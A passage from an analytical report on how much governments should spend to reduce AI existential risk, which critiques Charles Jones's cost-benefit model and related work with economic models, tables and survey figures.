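At the best budget, moving one more dollar from consumption to safety makes no difference to total welfare. Economists call the equation for this a first-order condition:

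*u*′(*c*) = −*δ*′(*x*) × *β* × *L*

The left side is the utility lost by consuming one dollar less. The right side is the fall in risk that the dollar buys, multiplied by the value of the future that extinction would destroy. This is the basic test from earlier, applied to the last dollar instead of a whole programme.

Jones rearranges the condition to show what determines the share of income, *s*, that should go to safety:

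*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ*(*x*) × *v*

The elasticity, *η*, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The last term, *v*, is the value of a person's future life as a multiple of their consumption.

### A product of lower bounds

Before he estimates anything carefully, Jones puts a low number on each of the three factors. He thinks it plausible that spending 1% more would cut the risk by at least 0.01% of itself, which makes the elasticity at least 0.01. He takes 1% over the next two decades as a reasonable benchmark for the risk. Average consumption in the United States was $56,000 in 2023, so a life worth $10 million is worth around 180 years of consumption. The product is

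0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

This is the purest floor argument in the economic literature on AI risk. A reader doesn't need a best guess for any of the factors, because if each is at least as high as its bound, their product is at least as high as the product of the bounds. In his January 2025 draft, Jones concluded that spending at least 1.8% of GDP is "likely optimal". By the March version, he had softened this to "could be optimal".

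The elasticity is the weak point because it depends on how much people already spend. When spending is close to zero, a one per cent increase adds almost nothing, so the elasticity is also close to zero unless the first dollars are extraordinarily productive. A lower bound of 0.01 can therefore fail when the question is whether to spend anything at all. Jones acknowledges that the calculation ignores how the factors change with spending.

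Jones's slides for a July 2025 meeting show how much this matters. In them he uses an elasticity of 0.1 and a risk of 0.1%, and again gets 1.8%. A few slides later he notes that if the risk were a fifth of his 1% baseline, or 0.2%, the best budget would be zero, even though that risk is higher than 0.1%. So the 1.8% isn't a true minimum, and someone who can defend a 0.1% floor on the probability still has to defend an elasticity of 0.1 at the budget they propose.

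### The risk function and the baseline

To solve the model properly, Jones has to say how the risk responds to money. With *p* as the catastrophe probability, his function is

*δ*(*x*) = (1 − *φ*) × *p* + *φ* × *p* × e^(−*αx*)

In Jones's model, one part of the risk remains however much is spent, and the other shrinks as spending rises, quickly at first and then more slowly. The largest share of the risk that spending could remove is *φ*, and *α* determines how quickly spending removes it.

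*α* is hard to judge intuitively, so Jones asks what share of the removable risk would disappear if society spent a year's GDP on the problem. His baseline answer is half. He also assumes that only half of the risk is removable, so spending a year's GDP would reduce a 1% risk to 0.75%.

| Assumption | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk with no spending | 1% | 0% to 2% |
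| Share of the risk that money could ever remove | 50% | 0% to 100% |
| Share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate | 50% | 0% to 99% |
| Value of remaining life | $10 million, or 180 years of consumption | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |
| Risk aversion coefficient | 2 | fixed |
| Discount factor | 0.99 per year | fixed |
| Weight on future generations | none | fixed |

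The $10 million value is for a 40-year-old with about 40 years left. If the risk arrives in ten years, she'll have only 30 years left, so Jones reduces the value to $7.5 million. After discounting, that is worth about 122 years of consumption.

With these numbers, the first-order condition becomes a single equation in the best share, *s*, and the probability, *p*:

e^(6.93*s*) = 423 × *p* × (1 − *s*)²

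The 6.93 is *α*, which follows from the assumption that a year's GDP removes half of the removable risk. The 423 is 6.93 multiplied by one half, the removable share of the risk, and by the 122 years of consumption. The left side grows with spending because each additional dollar removes less risk. The right side shrinks because a dollar matters more to people when they have less to live on. At a 1% risk, the two sides are equal when *s* is 15.8%, which is his headline result.

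### How the best budget moves with the probability

At the baseline, then, the United States should spend 15.8% of GDP on AI safety every year for ten years. Jones varies one assumption at a time:

| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
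| Money can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| A life is worth $15 million | 20.2% | 0.62% |
| The risk arrives in 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| The risk arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| Future people count as much as twice the present population's remaining lives | 29.5% | 0.56% |

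The budget always rises with the probability if the other assumptions stay fixed. On these figures, a government that could defend a floor of 0.5% would know that it should spend at least 8.3% of GDP, but not whether to spend 8.3%, 15.8% or 23.2%. The difference between the last two is over $2 trillion a year.

A floor on effectiveness would be even less useful, because knowing only that safety spending is at least fairly effective isn't enough to work out a minimum budget. The best budget is smaller if spending a year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk than if it eliminates half, because less money is needed to remove most of that risk. The best budget is also smaller if a year's GDP eliminates only 20%, because the money achieves too little.

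Since the best budget is zero at a risk of 0.1%, there must be a probability somewhere between 0.1% and 0.5% at which it becomes worth spending the first dollar. This section calls it the *switch-on probability*. Jones doesn't report it, but it follows from his condition for spending nothing, which is that the first dollar costs more in consumption than it gains in survival. As a rule of thumb, he finds that the best budget is zero if

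*ξ* × *T* × WTP < 1

Here *ξ* is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP eliminates, *T* is the number of years, and WTP is the amount people would pay to remove all the removable risk, in years of GDP. At the baseline these are 0.5, 10 and 0.6, and their product is 3. WTP is proportional to the probability, so the product falls to 1 when the probability is a third of its baseline, or about 0.33%.

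The rule of thumb replaces a logarithm with a simpler number and understates how much the first dollars achieve, so the exact equation gives a lower switch-on probability. When spending is zero, the left side of the equation is 1 and the right side is 423 × *p*, so the switch-on probability is 1/423, or about 0.24%.

The budget then rises steeply, from zero at a probability of 0.24% to more than 8% of GDP at 0.5%. If these figures were right, a floor of 0.5% would be enough to show that the government should spend a great deal, and disputes over the exact probability would matter little. Someone who thought it was 0.1% would still disagree, but few people's estimates would fall in the narrow range between no spending and heavy spending.

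### Ten million simulations

All the assumptions are uncertain, so Jones also solved the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from the ranges in the first table. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in 33.1% of the draws and at least 1% of GDP in 65.1%. Fewer than 2% of the draws fell in between, which again shows how abruptly the spending starts. The average was 18.4% when he gave some weight to future generations, and 20.7% when he left them out but allowed a risk of up to 10%.

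The 8.1% is the average of the best budgets across the draws, each calculated for a decision-maker who knows the true values. That average isn't the best budget for a government that doesn't know them. Gilson comes close to treating it as such when he writes that optimal spending in the simulations was "slightly more than 8% of GDP".

Suppose the only uncertainty is whether the risk of extinction is zero or 2%, with each equally likely. A decision-maker who knew the risk would spend nothing if it were zero and 23.2% if it were 2%, for an average of 11.6%. A real government has to set its budget before it finds out, so it faces a 1% chance of extinction, for which the best budget is 15.8%. The average is too low because the first percentage point of risk adds 15.8 points to the best budget, while the second adds only 7.4.

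For the same reason, the 33.1% is the chance that a government would wish it had spent nothing if it later learned the truth, not the chance that it ought to spend nothing.

If the risk is the only unknown, the planner needs its average over the whole range of possible values, which is a point probability. A floor on the risk gives only a minimum for that average. A government that uses simulations to set a total budget still needs a point probability, because someone has to choose the ranges, and choosing 0% to 2% already implies an average of 1%.

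Lashkari suggests a different way to handle the uncertainty. People often dislike not knowing the odds, and economists represent this *ambiguity aversion* with a decision-maker who considers a set of probabilities and plans for the worst of them. For safety spending, the worst is the highest probability, so such a government would set its budget by the top of the range, and a floor would not affect the decision. He also points out that the model includes only one decision, whereas a real government will learn about the danger as AI develops and can adjust its spending.

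### Checking the accounting

The arithmetic in the rest of this section is this report's own unless credited to someone else. It suggests that the published budgets are much too high given their assumptions.

Spending 15.8% of income every year for ten years costs 1.58 years of income. At Jones's figure of $56,000 a year, that is about $88,000 per person. In return, the risk of extinction falls by 0.33 percentage points, from 1% to 0.67%. People should be willing to pay about $33,000 for this at $10 million per life, or $25,000 at the $7.5 million he uses for people ten years older.

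A budget that costs more than it is worth can't be the best one, since spending nothing would be better. Diminishing returns don't explain the gap either. In the baseline, spending can remove at most half of a 1% risk, and removing that half would be worth $50,000 per person, still far less than the $88,000 cost. The same problem appears at other probabilities, such as a 0.5% risk, where the recommended 8.3% of GDP costs about $46,000 per person and buys a reduction worth about $11,000.

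The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. Jones sets income in the first period equal to 1 and notes in a footnote that a year's GDP is then one tenth, because the period lasts ten years. He therefore measures spending in units of ten years' income, but he measures the value of remaining life, which he puts at 180, in units of one year's consumption. In ten-year units it should be 18. As a result, the value of life relative to money in the model is ten times what the $10 million VSL implies.

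One can also count everything in single years. The value of life then stays at 180, but the decision-maker gives up *s* of her income in each of ten years, so one has to count that sacrifice ten times, where Jones counts it once. This leads to the same correction.

With matching units, the adjusted value of life is 12.2 and not 122, and the 423 in the equation becomes 42.3:

e^(6.93*s*) = 42.3 × *p* × (1 − *s*)²

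The switch-on probability is now 1/42.3, or about 2.4%. At a 1% risk the first dollar of spending buys only 42 cents' worth of safety, so the best budget is zero. The published budgets are still correct for risks ten times as high, because the equation depends only on the product of the probability and the value of life:

| Risk with no spending | Best share as published | Best share with matching units |
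|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0% |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0% |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0% |
| 5% | not reported | 8.3% |
| 10% | not reported | 15.8% |

Of the twelve scenarios in the earlier table, only the one that counts future people still supports any spending, and its best budget falls from 29.5% of GDP to 2.7%. In the scenario where spending a year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk, the first dollar returns 98 cents, just short of breaking even.

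The simulations change in the same way. In a rough recalculation with the same ranges, the best budget is zero in about 85% of draws. With the original units, the same method gives 33%, which matches the published figure. If the risk can be as high as 10%, about half of the draws still support some spending.

Jones may have an answer to this, but his later statements and the published discussions of the paper don't contain one. In the abstract of the book chapter version, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones still says that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most scenarios, which would be surprising if he had changed the units elsewhere in the chapter. His August 2025 slides give the same averages as the March version, and he repeats the 1% and 8% figures in Gilson's January 2026 article. Chevalier doesn't discuss the units.

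Lashkari comes closest to the problem. He rewrites the first-order condition in dollars, so that the value of life is $10 million and *x* is a sum of money per person. With an elasticity of 0.01, *x* is $1,000, which he sets beside Jones's baseline of 16% of $86,000, or about $14,000. He puts question marks by the $1,000, apparently because he doubts the elasticity. But the *x* in his equation is a single payment, whereas the published budget consists of ten annual payments of about $14,000 each. He doesn't mention this difference in his slides.

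Jones says his $10 million figure is conservative, since AI may make people richer, and a defender of the published budgets could argue that it is too low for life after AI. For the first dollar to be worth spending at a 1% risk, future life would have to be worth about 2.4 times as much as he assumes. Wealth alone can't raise it that far in his model, because with a risk aversion coefficient of 2, even unlimited consumption would raise the value of a year of life by only about a fifth. Longer lives could raise it enough if AI cured enough diseases to more than double the years that people have left. That is a much stronger assumption than the VSL that US agencies use, and a case for spending that relies on it is no longer conservative.

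### What survives

The willingness-to-pay figure still holds, because it isn't calculated with Jones's model. Spread over 20 years, $100,000 per person is $5,000 a year, or about 6% of GDP per person, close to Jones's 5%. *The Economics of p(doom)* gives a figure of at least 10% of consumption a year, which comes from a different model and isn't affected either. But both figures are for removing the risk completely, so neither is a recommended budget.

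The case for a large budget also holds at higher probabilities. When the units match, the best budget is 8.3% of GDP if there is a 5% chance of extinction within the decade. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. So someone who takes the survey at face value and thinks the danger will come soon can still accept something like his original conclusion.

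But the exact probability now matters far more. Lashkari lists several biases that could have distorted the survey answers, including overconfidence, the wording of the questions and the way people compress probabilities when they report them. He also quotes critics who object that people already worried about existential risk designed the survey. With a switch-on probability of 0.24%, the case for spending would stand even if the researchers had overstated the risk tenfold, because the true figure would still be 0.5%. With a switch-on probability of 2.4%, the case fails if they overstated the risk by a little more than a factor of two. The case used to require only a modest floor, but it now requires something close to a point probability, or a floor that many people would refuse to grant.

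The product of lower bounds still supports spending, but less of it. The 180 is again measured against a single year's consumption, so the result is 1.8% of one year's consumption, not 1.8% of each year's consumption for a decade. That is about $1,000 per person, the same as Lashkari's figure, or $340 billion in total for the United States. If the elasticity stays at 0.01 at every level of spending, the best total is proportional to the probability, and a probability floor of 0.3% supports spending about $100 billion.

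Jones ends his August slides with a more modest claim, that it is straightforward to justify spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion. His own risk function doesn't support this at a 1% risk. A single $100 billion programme costs $294 per person, about half of 1% of a year's consumption. According to the function, it would lower the risk by 0.0018 percentage points, or 1 in 55,000, which is less than the break-even reduction of 0.0029 points from the previous section. At $10 million per life, and with no allowance for delay, the $100 billion programme would produce $62 billion in benefits.

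For the same 1% risk, the product of lower bounds supports spending $340 billion, while the risk function supports spending nothing. The difference comes from their assumptions about the first few billion dollars. A constant elasticity makes those dollars extremely productive, because almost nothing has been spent yet and a small sum is a large percentage increase. In the risk function, the first dollar is only about 40% more productive than the average dollar in a budget equal to a year's GDP. Neither assumption rests on evidence about safety work, and Jones ends his July slides by asking what evidence there is on how well the spending works. At a 1% risk, the $100 billion programme breaks even if it removes about 0.3% of the risk, but his function implies it would remove a little under 0.2%.

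## How much risk the spending removes

The benefit of safety spending depends on the relative risk reduction as well as the probability of catastrophe. That reduction could be zero, or negative if the programme increases the risk. Even proof that AI has at least a 10% chance of killing everyone would not justify spending $100 billion on a programme that doesn't reduce that risk.

The $100 billion programme has to lower the probability by about 0.003 percentage points to break even. Dividing that figure by the relative risk reduction gives the break-even probability:

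| Share of the risk removed | Break-even probability | Break-even probability if the benefit comes in ten years, discounted at 7% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.06% | 0.12% |
| 0.5% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.05% | 6% | 12% |
| 0.005% | 59% | None (the programme always fails) |

Earlier work makes widely different assumptions about how much risk the spending removes. Shulman and Thornley assume a cut of 0.1 percentage points, about 5% of the risk they start from, although their package costs more than Jones's $100 billion and is mostly for pandemics. Jones's baseline assumes that $100 billion removes slightly less than 0.2% of the risk, which makes the break-even probability about 1.6%.

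### Evidence on spending

Researchers can measure some effects of AI safety spending, such as whether a new test detects hidden dangerous abilities in a model. Estimating how much a better test changes the probability of extinction takes several more steps, and each is a matter of judgement. Researchers can't avoid those steps by comparing extinction rates between countries that spent heavily on AI safety and countries that spent little, because no such data exist.

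One could ask experts to make that judgement. The survey of AI researchers that Jones cites gives a median probability of catastrophe, but it doesn't show how much another billion dollars would change that probability. A more useful survey would collect two probabilities from each person, one with the programme and one without, and would have to include people who don't stand to receive the money.

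Even present spending is uncertain. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) puts the worldwide total for 2024 at just over $100 million. (An OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten.) The pseudonymous forum post was written with the help of AI and gives no source for this figure. The total also depends on what counts as safety spending, since training a model to refuse dangerous requests is both safety work and product development. The post mentions fairly rapid growth in funding over the past decade, so spending in 2025 and 2026 was probably higher.

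Impatient_Longtermist compares this total with Jones's recommended budgets and concludes that the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times more. Apart from the doubts about those budgets, the ratio shows that present spending is small but not what additional spending would achieve.

If the $100 million figure is roughly right, the $100 billion programme would multiply spending by about a thousand, and returns would very likely diminish along the way. Funders tend to choose the most promising projects first, and it takes years to train researchers. Suppose, purely for illustration, that every tenfold increase in spending removes 0.2% of whatever risk is left:

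| Increase in total spending | Extra cost | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million to $1 billion | $0.9 billion | 0.013% |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | $9 billion | 0.13% |
| $10 billion to $100 billion | $90 billion | 1.3% |
| Whole programme | $99.9 billion | 0.5% |

With a floor of 1%, the programme as a whole passes the test, but the last $90 billion fails it. The return on the first $10 billion is high enough to offset the poor return on the rest. A government that could defend only the 1% floor should fund a $10 billion programme and wait for better evidence before spending more.

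Returns may not diminish so smoothly. Some safety experiments may require training very large models, which a field with $100 million can't afford, so the second billion might remove more risk than the first. But this argument depends on particular projects, so someone who wants $100 billion should be able to say what the last $90 billion would pay for.

### When safety work raises the risk

Safety research can also make a danger worse. The philosopher David Thorstad gives the example of asteroid defence in *High risk, low reward*. Some people who are very worried about extinction, including Ord, oppose research on deflecting asteroids because the technology would also have mining and military uses, and they think people would be more likely to send an asteroid towards Earth than away from it.

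With AI, the main worry is that safety work speeds up the development of more capable systems. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, so the company that sells it earns more and can build the next model sooner. Some researchers trained on safety grants will later take jobs making models more powerful. A safety test could also do harm if a dangerous model passes it.

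If safety spending also speeds up AI development, the effect on a floor argument depends on whether the resulting harm grows with the underlying risk. Suppose it does, and the programme removes 0.5% of the risk through better safety techniques but adds 0.4% by speeding up development. The net reduction is 0.1%, and the break-even probability rises from 0.6% to about 3%. If the programme adds 0.6% instead, it does harm at every probability, and a higher floor strengthens the case against it.

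The harm might instead be a fixed amount. Suppose the programme removes 0.5% of the existing risk but adds 0.01 percentage points of new risk, however large the existing risk is. The break-even probability is then

(0.003 + 0.01) / 0.5% ≈ 2.6%

Here a higher probability still strengthens the case, so a floor argument can work. But a hundredth of a percentage point, which is far too small for anyone to detect, raises the required floor from 0.6% to 2.6%.

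Funders can reduce the problem, but not eliminate it, by choosing work with few commercial uses, such as securing data centres against theft. A proposal that reports only the gross reduction in risk therefore leaves out part of the calculation.

### When danger and difficulty go together

People who argue from a floor tend to estimate the probability and the effect of the money separately, which can go badly wrong if money achieves least where the danger is greatest. Suppose there are two possibilities:

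| | The problem is manageable | The problem is very hard |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe probability | 1% | 20% |
| Share of the risk removed by $100 billion | 1% | 0.01% |
| Absolute risk reduction | 0.01 points | 0.002 points |
| Benefit | $340 billion | $68 billion |

The programme is a good buy if the problem is manageable and a bad one if it is very hard.

If an official gives each possibility even odds, the programme is worth the average of the two benefits, or $204 billion. But suppose she averages the probabilities first (10.5%), then averages the shares removed (0.505%), and multiplies the results. She will value the programme at $1.8 trillion, almost nine times too much. The mistake is to ignore the last term in the standard formula for the average of a product:

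average of (*p* × *r*) = average *p* × average *r* + covariance of *p* and *r*

The covariance is negative here because the money does least where the risk is highest.

To be cautious, she could use a separate lower bound for each factor. The lowest probability is 1% and the lowest share of risk removed is 0.01%, so the programme is worth at least $3.4 billion. That is true but not very useful, because it combines the low probability from the manageable scenario with the small share removed in the very hard one. To find the actual minimum, $68 billion, she has to multiply the probability by the share removed within each scenario and then compare the results.

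In this example, the programme at least covers its cost on average as long as the chance that the problem is very hard is below 88%, which corresponds to an overall catastrophe probability of about 18%. It therefore covers its cost if that overall probability is 1% or 10%, but not if it is 20%. As a result, convincing the official that AI is more dangerous than she thought may also convince her not to fund the programme.

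A higher risk could just as well mean that spending removes more of it. If the risk is high because companies skip cheap precautions, spending will reduce it a lot, and a calculation that uses the floor probability will understate the benefit. If worldwide spending is close to $100 million, neglect probably explains at least some of the risk.

In a middle case, the programme cuts the odds of catastrophe by the same proportion whatever the starting probability. The absolute risk reduction is then roughly proportional to *p* × (1 − *p*), which is highest at 50% and the same at 99% as at 1%. With a 1% floor, the programme therefore does at least as much good at any probability up to 99% as it does at the floor, and the argument fails only for people who think extinction is practically certain. For a floor to fail at more moderate probabilities, the effect of the money has to fall much faster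 as the probability rises, as it does in the two-scenario example.

### Impatience

A floor argument could fail even if spending always removed the same proportion of the risk. Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that a higher risk of extinction makes people less willing to invest in preventing it.

Their argument is about discounting. People prefer to consume sooner partly because they might not be alive later. In the model, each person has a chance *m* of dying in any year, and humanity as a whole has a chance *M* of going extinct. A selfish person multiplies the value of consumption *t* years from now by

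(1 − *m*)^*t* × (1 − *M*)^*t*

and doesn't care which of the two kills her. Someone who cares about her descendants as much as herself can ignore *m*, provided births keep pace with deaths, since her children will be there to consume when she isn't. But she can't ignore *M*, because extinction would kill them too. Growiec and Prettner also consider a person who values descendants only for the genes they share. She discounts for some of her own mortality as well, and for all of the extinction risk.

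If people believe that *M* is higher, they become more impatient. With an annual extinction risk of 0.1%, a benefit 30 years away keeps 97% of its value, but with a risk of 5% it keeps only 21%. Growiec and Prettner conclude that this impatience gives humanity less incentive to reduce the risk, which makes extinction even more likely. They give this as one reason governments spend so little on preventing catastrophes.

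But their model doesn't include a decision about prevention. It shows how extinction risk lowers the value of future consumption, which is a good reason not to build a factory that will take 30 years to pay off. A safety programme is different because when the risk is higher, there is also more of it for the programme to remove.

Suppose a research programme takes twenty years to produce results and then removes a fixed share of the extinction risk in the following decade. If the risk is *d* in every decade, humanity has to survive the first two decades for the research to matter, so the benefit is proportional to

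(1 − *d*)² × *d*

With the value of a life held fixed, the benefit rises until *d*, the risk per decade, reaches one third. At that point the benefit is about 15 times what it is at 1%. It falls below its value at 1% only if the risk exceeds about 90% per decade. If a programme works immediately, the benefit never falls as the risk rises. The paradox is therefore a good reason to prefer quick measures to slow ones if the danger is near, but it rarely refutes a floor argument.

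Growiec and Prettner make an exception when people believe that an intervention will work. People can then approve it and lower their estimate of the risk at the same time. The exception covers any programme with a credible relative risk reduction, which a floor argument needs anyway. The paradox may still matter politically, because voters who hear that extinction is likely, but not that the risk can be reduced, may decide to enjoy the time they have.

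### Surviving one danger to face the next

Thorstad gives a different reason to doubt that high risk makes prevention more valuable. If humanity faces a high risk in every century, surviving this century gains little, because something else will probably kill everyone soon afterwards.

In the simplest version of his model, which he takes from Ord, every century of human existence has the same value, *v*, and the same extinction risk, *h*. The expected value of the future is

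*v* × (1 − *h*) / *h*

which is four centuries' worth at a risk of 20% and almost a thousand centuries' worth at 0.1%. Now suppose a programme removes a share *r* of this century's risk and has no effect on later ones. It raises the chance of survival by *r* × *h*. Surviving is worth *v* / *h*, counting this century and the expected value of those that follow. Multiplying the two gives *r* × *v*, and the level of risk drops out. Halving a 20% risk is worth exactly as much as halving a 2% risk.

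If the programme instead cuts the risk by a fixed number of percentage points, it is worth less when the risk is higher. Higher risk also makes the programme worth less if later centuries are more valuable than this one. When value grows by the same amount each century, removing 10% of this century's risk is worth half of this century's value if the risk is 20%, and 50 times this century's value if the risk is 0.2%.

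This is a serious problem for anyone who justifies safety spending by the huge number of people who might live in the distant future. A floor on the present risk does not help their case in the simplest model, and a higher risk weakens it in the model with growth. They need a ceiling on the risk in later centuries.

It is much less of a problem for a case that counts only people alive today, as the $100 billion example does. Take people who would otherwise live another 40 years, and suppose that they face an extinction risk of *M* in each of those years. Removing a share *r* of this year's risk gives each of them, on average,

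*r* × [1 − (1 − *M*)^40]

extra years of life. As *M* rises from 0.1% to 5%, this grows about 22-fold. The basic test would predict a 50-fold increase, so it exaggerates how quickly the case strengthens. But the gain never falls, because these people have only 40 years to lose and can't lose millions of future centuries to some later danger.

Someone who does want to count future generations can argue that the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan called the present a "time of perils", in which people have acquired the power to destroy themselves but not yet the wisdom to handle it. If they get through it, the risk falls to a low level and a long future follows. Thorstad calculates what it would then be worth to remove 10% of this century's risk, if the risk is 20% per century until the danger passes:

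| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 5 centuries | Danger lasts 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 centuries | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 3.0 |

The programme is very valuable only if the danger passes quickly and the later risk is tiny. Nearly all of the value comes from reaching safety, and that part is proportional to *h* × (1 − *h*)^(*N* − 1), where *h* is the risk per century and *N* is the number of dangerous centuries. This is highest when *h* is 1/*N*, so the case for spending strengthens until the risk reaches 50% per century if the danger lasts for two centuries, but only until it reaches 5% if the danger lasts for twenty. If AI is dangerous for only one century and life is safe afterwards, *N* is 1 and a higher risk always strengthens the case.

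Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far, because technology created the present danger and future technology will be more powerful. Humanity might grow wiser, for instance by uniting so that each government considers everyone's survival and not only its own citizens'. But unity would make the issue at most twenty times as important to a government that already answers for 5% of the world's population, and he thinks the risk has to fall by much more than that. He leaves aside whether AI itself might end the danger, which is a large omission for anyone deciding about AI safety.

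*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, argues that the long-run risk might be low even if it never falls. It compares an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, which it attributes to the economist Nicholas Stern, with the economist Yew-Kwang Ng's view that this is at least ten times too high. Humanity would last 1,000 years on average at 0.1% a year and 10,000 years at 0.01%. Someone who finds both figures equally credible should expect about 5,500 years, whereas averaging the two risks first would give only about 1,800. So a small chance that later centuries are safe can support much of the case for surviving this one.

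### Growing out of the danger

Economic growth might end the time of perils. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2020), Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they devote more of their resources to safety. On his account, risk rises at first and then falls. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve and have used it to describe pollution as countries develop.

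As Thorstad sets out the model, the risk at any time is proportional to

*C*^*ε* / *H*^*β*

where *C* is the output of consumption goods and *H* is the output of safety. The exponents show how strongly each affects the risk. Suppose *ε* is 1 and *β* is one half. If consumption doubles, safety output has to quadruple just to keep the risk where it was. If *ε* is much larger than *β*, safety work can't keep up, and Aschenbrenner accepts that an eventual catastrophe may then be unavoidable. Spending now would only postpone it. That is still worth paying for if the people who pay are the ones who get the extra years, but it would undermine a case that relies on a long future.

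Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue in the latest version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) that, if some dangerous technology already exists, technological progress can lower the total risk by producing better safety technology and by making people rich enough to want more safety. They find that the growth rate that minimises risk is usually positive and may well be high. In the previous version (2024), they also say that faster growth shortens the time people spend at each dangerous level of technology.

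If this is right, a safety programme that speeds up development may do less damage than its critics fear. But the 2024 result applies to acceleration that affects all sectors equally. A programme that speeds up only AI could bring the danger forward without producing the wealth, or the safety improvements elsewhere, needed to deal with it.

The optimistic result also depends on governments responding sensibly to the risk. Carl Shulman objected that the 2020 paper treats safety policy as if all of humanity chose it together to maximise its welfare. Thorstad points out that each country would prefer others to pay. He also objects that the 2020 model represents the risk as coming from consumption, when most of it comes from technology.

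The case for extra spending today is also weaker if governments and companies will respond better to the risk later. The catastrophe probability should already account for the safety work they will do anyway. If they will do a lot more as they get richer, a programme that starts now may only bring that work forward by a few years. Its benefit would then be the risk it removes in those years, which could be large if dangerous AI arrives soon and close to zero if it arrives in fifty years. An advocate who assumes that governments will manage the danger well when she values the future should assume the same when she estimates the probability.

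### Several catastrophes at once

Even if a government has a defensible floor for each of several catastrophes, and preventing any one of them passes the test, it shouldn't necessarily prevent them all. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows why with an example of two catastrophes that are certain to happen, each of which would halve future consumption. The example assumes a risk aversion coefficient of 2.

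Society would give up 40% of its consumption to prevent either of these catastrophes while the other still threatened. If preventing each costs 35%, each looks worthwhile on its own, but the best choice is to prevent only one. Paying for the first makes people poorer, so they feel further sacrifices more keenly and would give up only 33% of what they have left to prevent the second. Society would therefore give up only 60% of its consumption to prevent both, rather than 80%.

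In the general version, each catastrophe has a benefit of prevention, *B*, and a cost, *K*, both measured in terms of well-being. The government should choose the group of projects with the highest value of

(1 + sum of the *B*s) / product of the (1 + *K*)s

so that, as Martin and Pindyck put it, benefits add but costs multiply. Choosing the best project first and then the next best can give the wrong answer. In one of their examples, the project that would be best on its own scores 1.33, all three together score 1.37, and the other two without it score 1.41.

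They apply the rule to rough estimates for seven threats: a deadly virus, climate change, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. Preventing each one passes a cost-benefit test when considered alone. But with a risk aversion coefficient of 2, the government should prevent all except climate change and earthquakes. With a coefficient of 4, it should prevent the virus, climate change, nuclear terrorism and floods, but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes.

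The rule implies that a further project needs a benefit-cost ratio above 1 plus the sum of the *B*s for the catastrophes that the government is already preventing. Their estimates put this hurdle at about 1.5 with a coefficient of 2 and 4.8 with a coefficient of 4. If the same hurdle applied to a $100 billion AI programme that removes 0.5% of the risk, its break-even probability would rise from 0.6% to about 0.9% with a coefficient of 2 or 2.8% with a coefficient of 4. A floor of 1% would therefore be enough only with the lower coefficient.

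The hurdle applies only if the government is preventing the other catastrophes, and mostly it isn't. The hurdle also disappears if the coefficient of risk aversion is 1. Martin and Pindyck show that the government can then judge each project separately, whatever its size.

Their rule also covers only catastrophes that make people poorer. With a coefficient above 1, each such threat raises the value of preventing the others, because a catastrophe hurts more when people have already lost a lot to another. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck 2019) finds that the same is true of an economic collapse and a pandemic that kills part of the population. Extinction leaves no survivors to be poorer, so a second extinction risk instead lowers the value of preventing the first, as in Thorstad's model, because the people saved may die of the second.

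A high risk of death makes safety more valuable in one way. Money is less useful to someone who probably won't live to spend it, so she will pay more for each percentage point of risk removed. Economists call this the "dead anyway" effect. In Martin and Pindyck's formula for the value of a statistical life (VSL), if money has no value after death, the VSL is 25% higher at a 20% risk of death than at a negligible one, and twice as high at 50%. Money has no value to anyone after an extinction, but people could still enjoy theirs for years beforehand, so the real increase would probably be smaller.

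## Defending a lower bound on the probability

If a $100 billion programme removes 0.5% of the risk, it pays for itself only when the probability of catastrophe is at least about 0.6%. An advocate has to persuade an official that the probability is that high. There are no past cases from which to estimate it, so most advocates start with expert opinion.

### Surveys and a tournament

For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the research group AI Impacts collected answers from 2,778 AI researchers. The question that journalists quote most often asked for the probability, with no time limit, that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered this version of the question, with a median of 5% and a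 mean of 16.2%.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that the group emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published at six leading venues. It got 2,052 responses, a response rate of about 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median rose to 10%, but the mean rose only to 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, puts the lower quartile at 1%, so about a quarter of respondents gave 1% or less.

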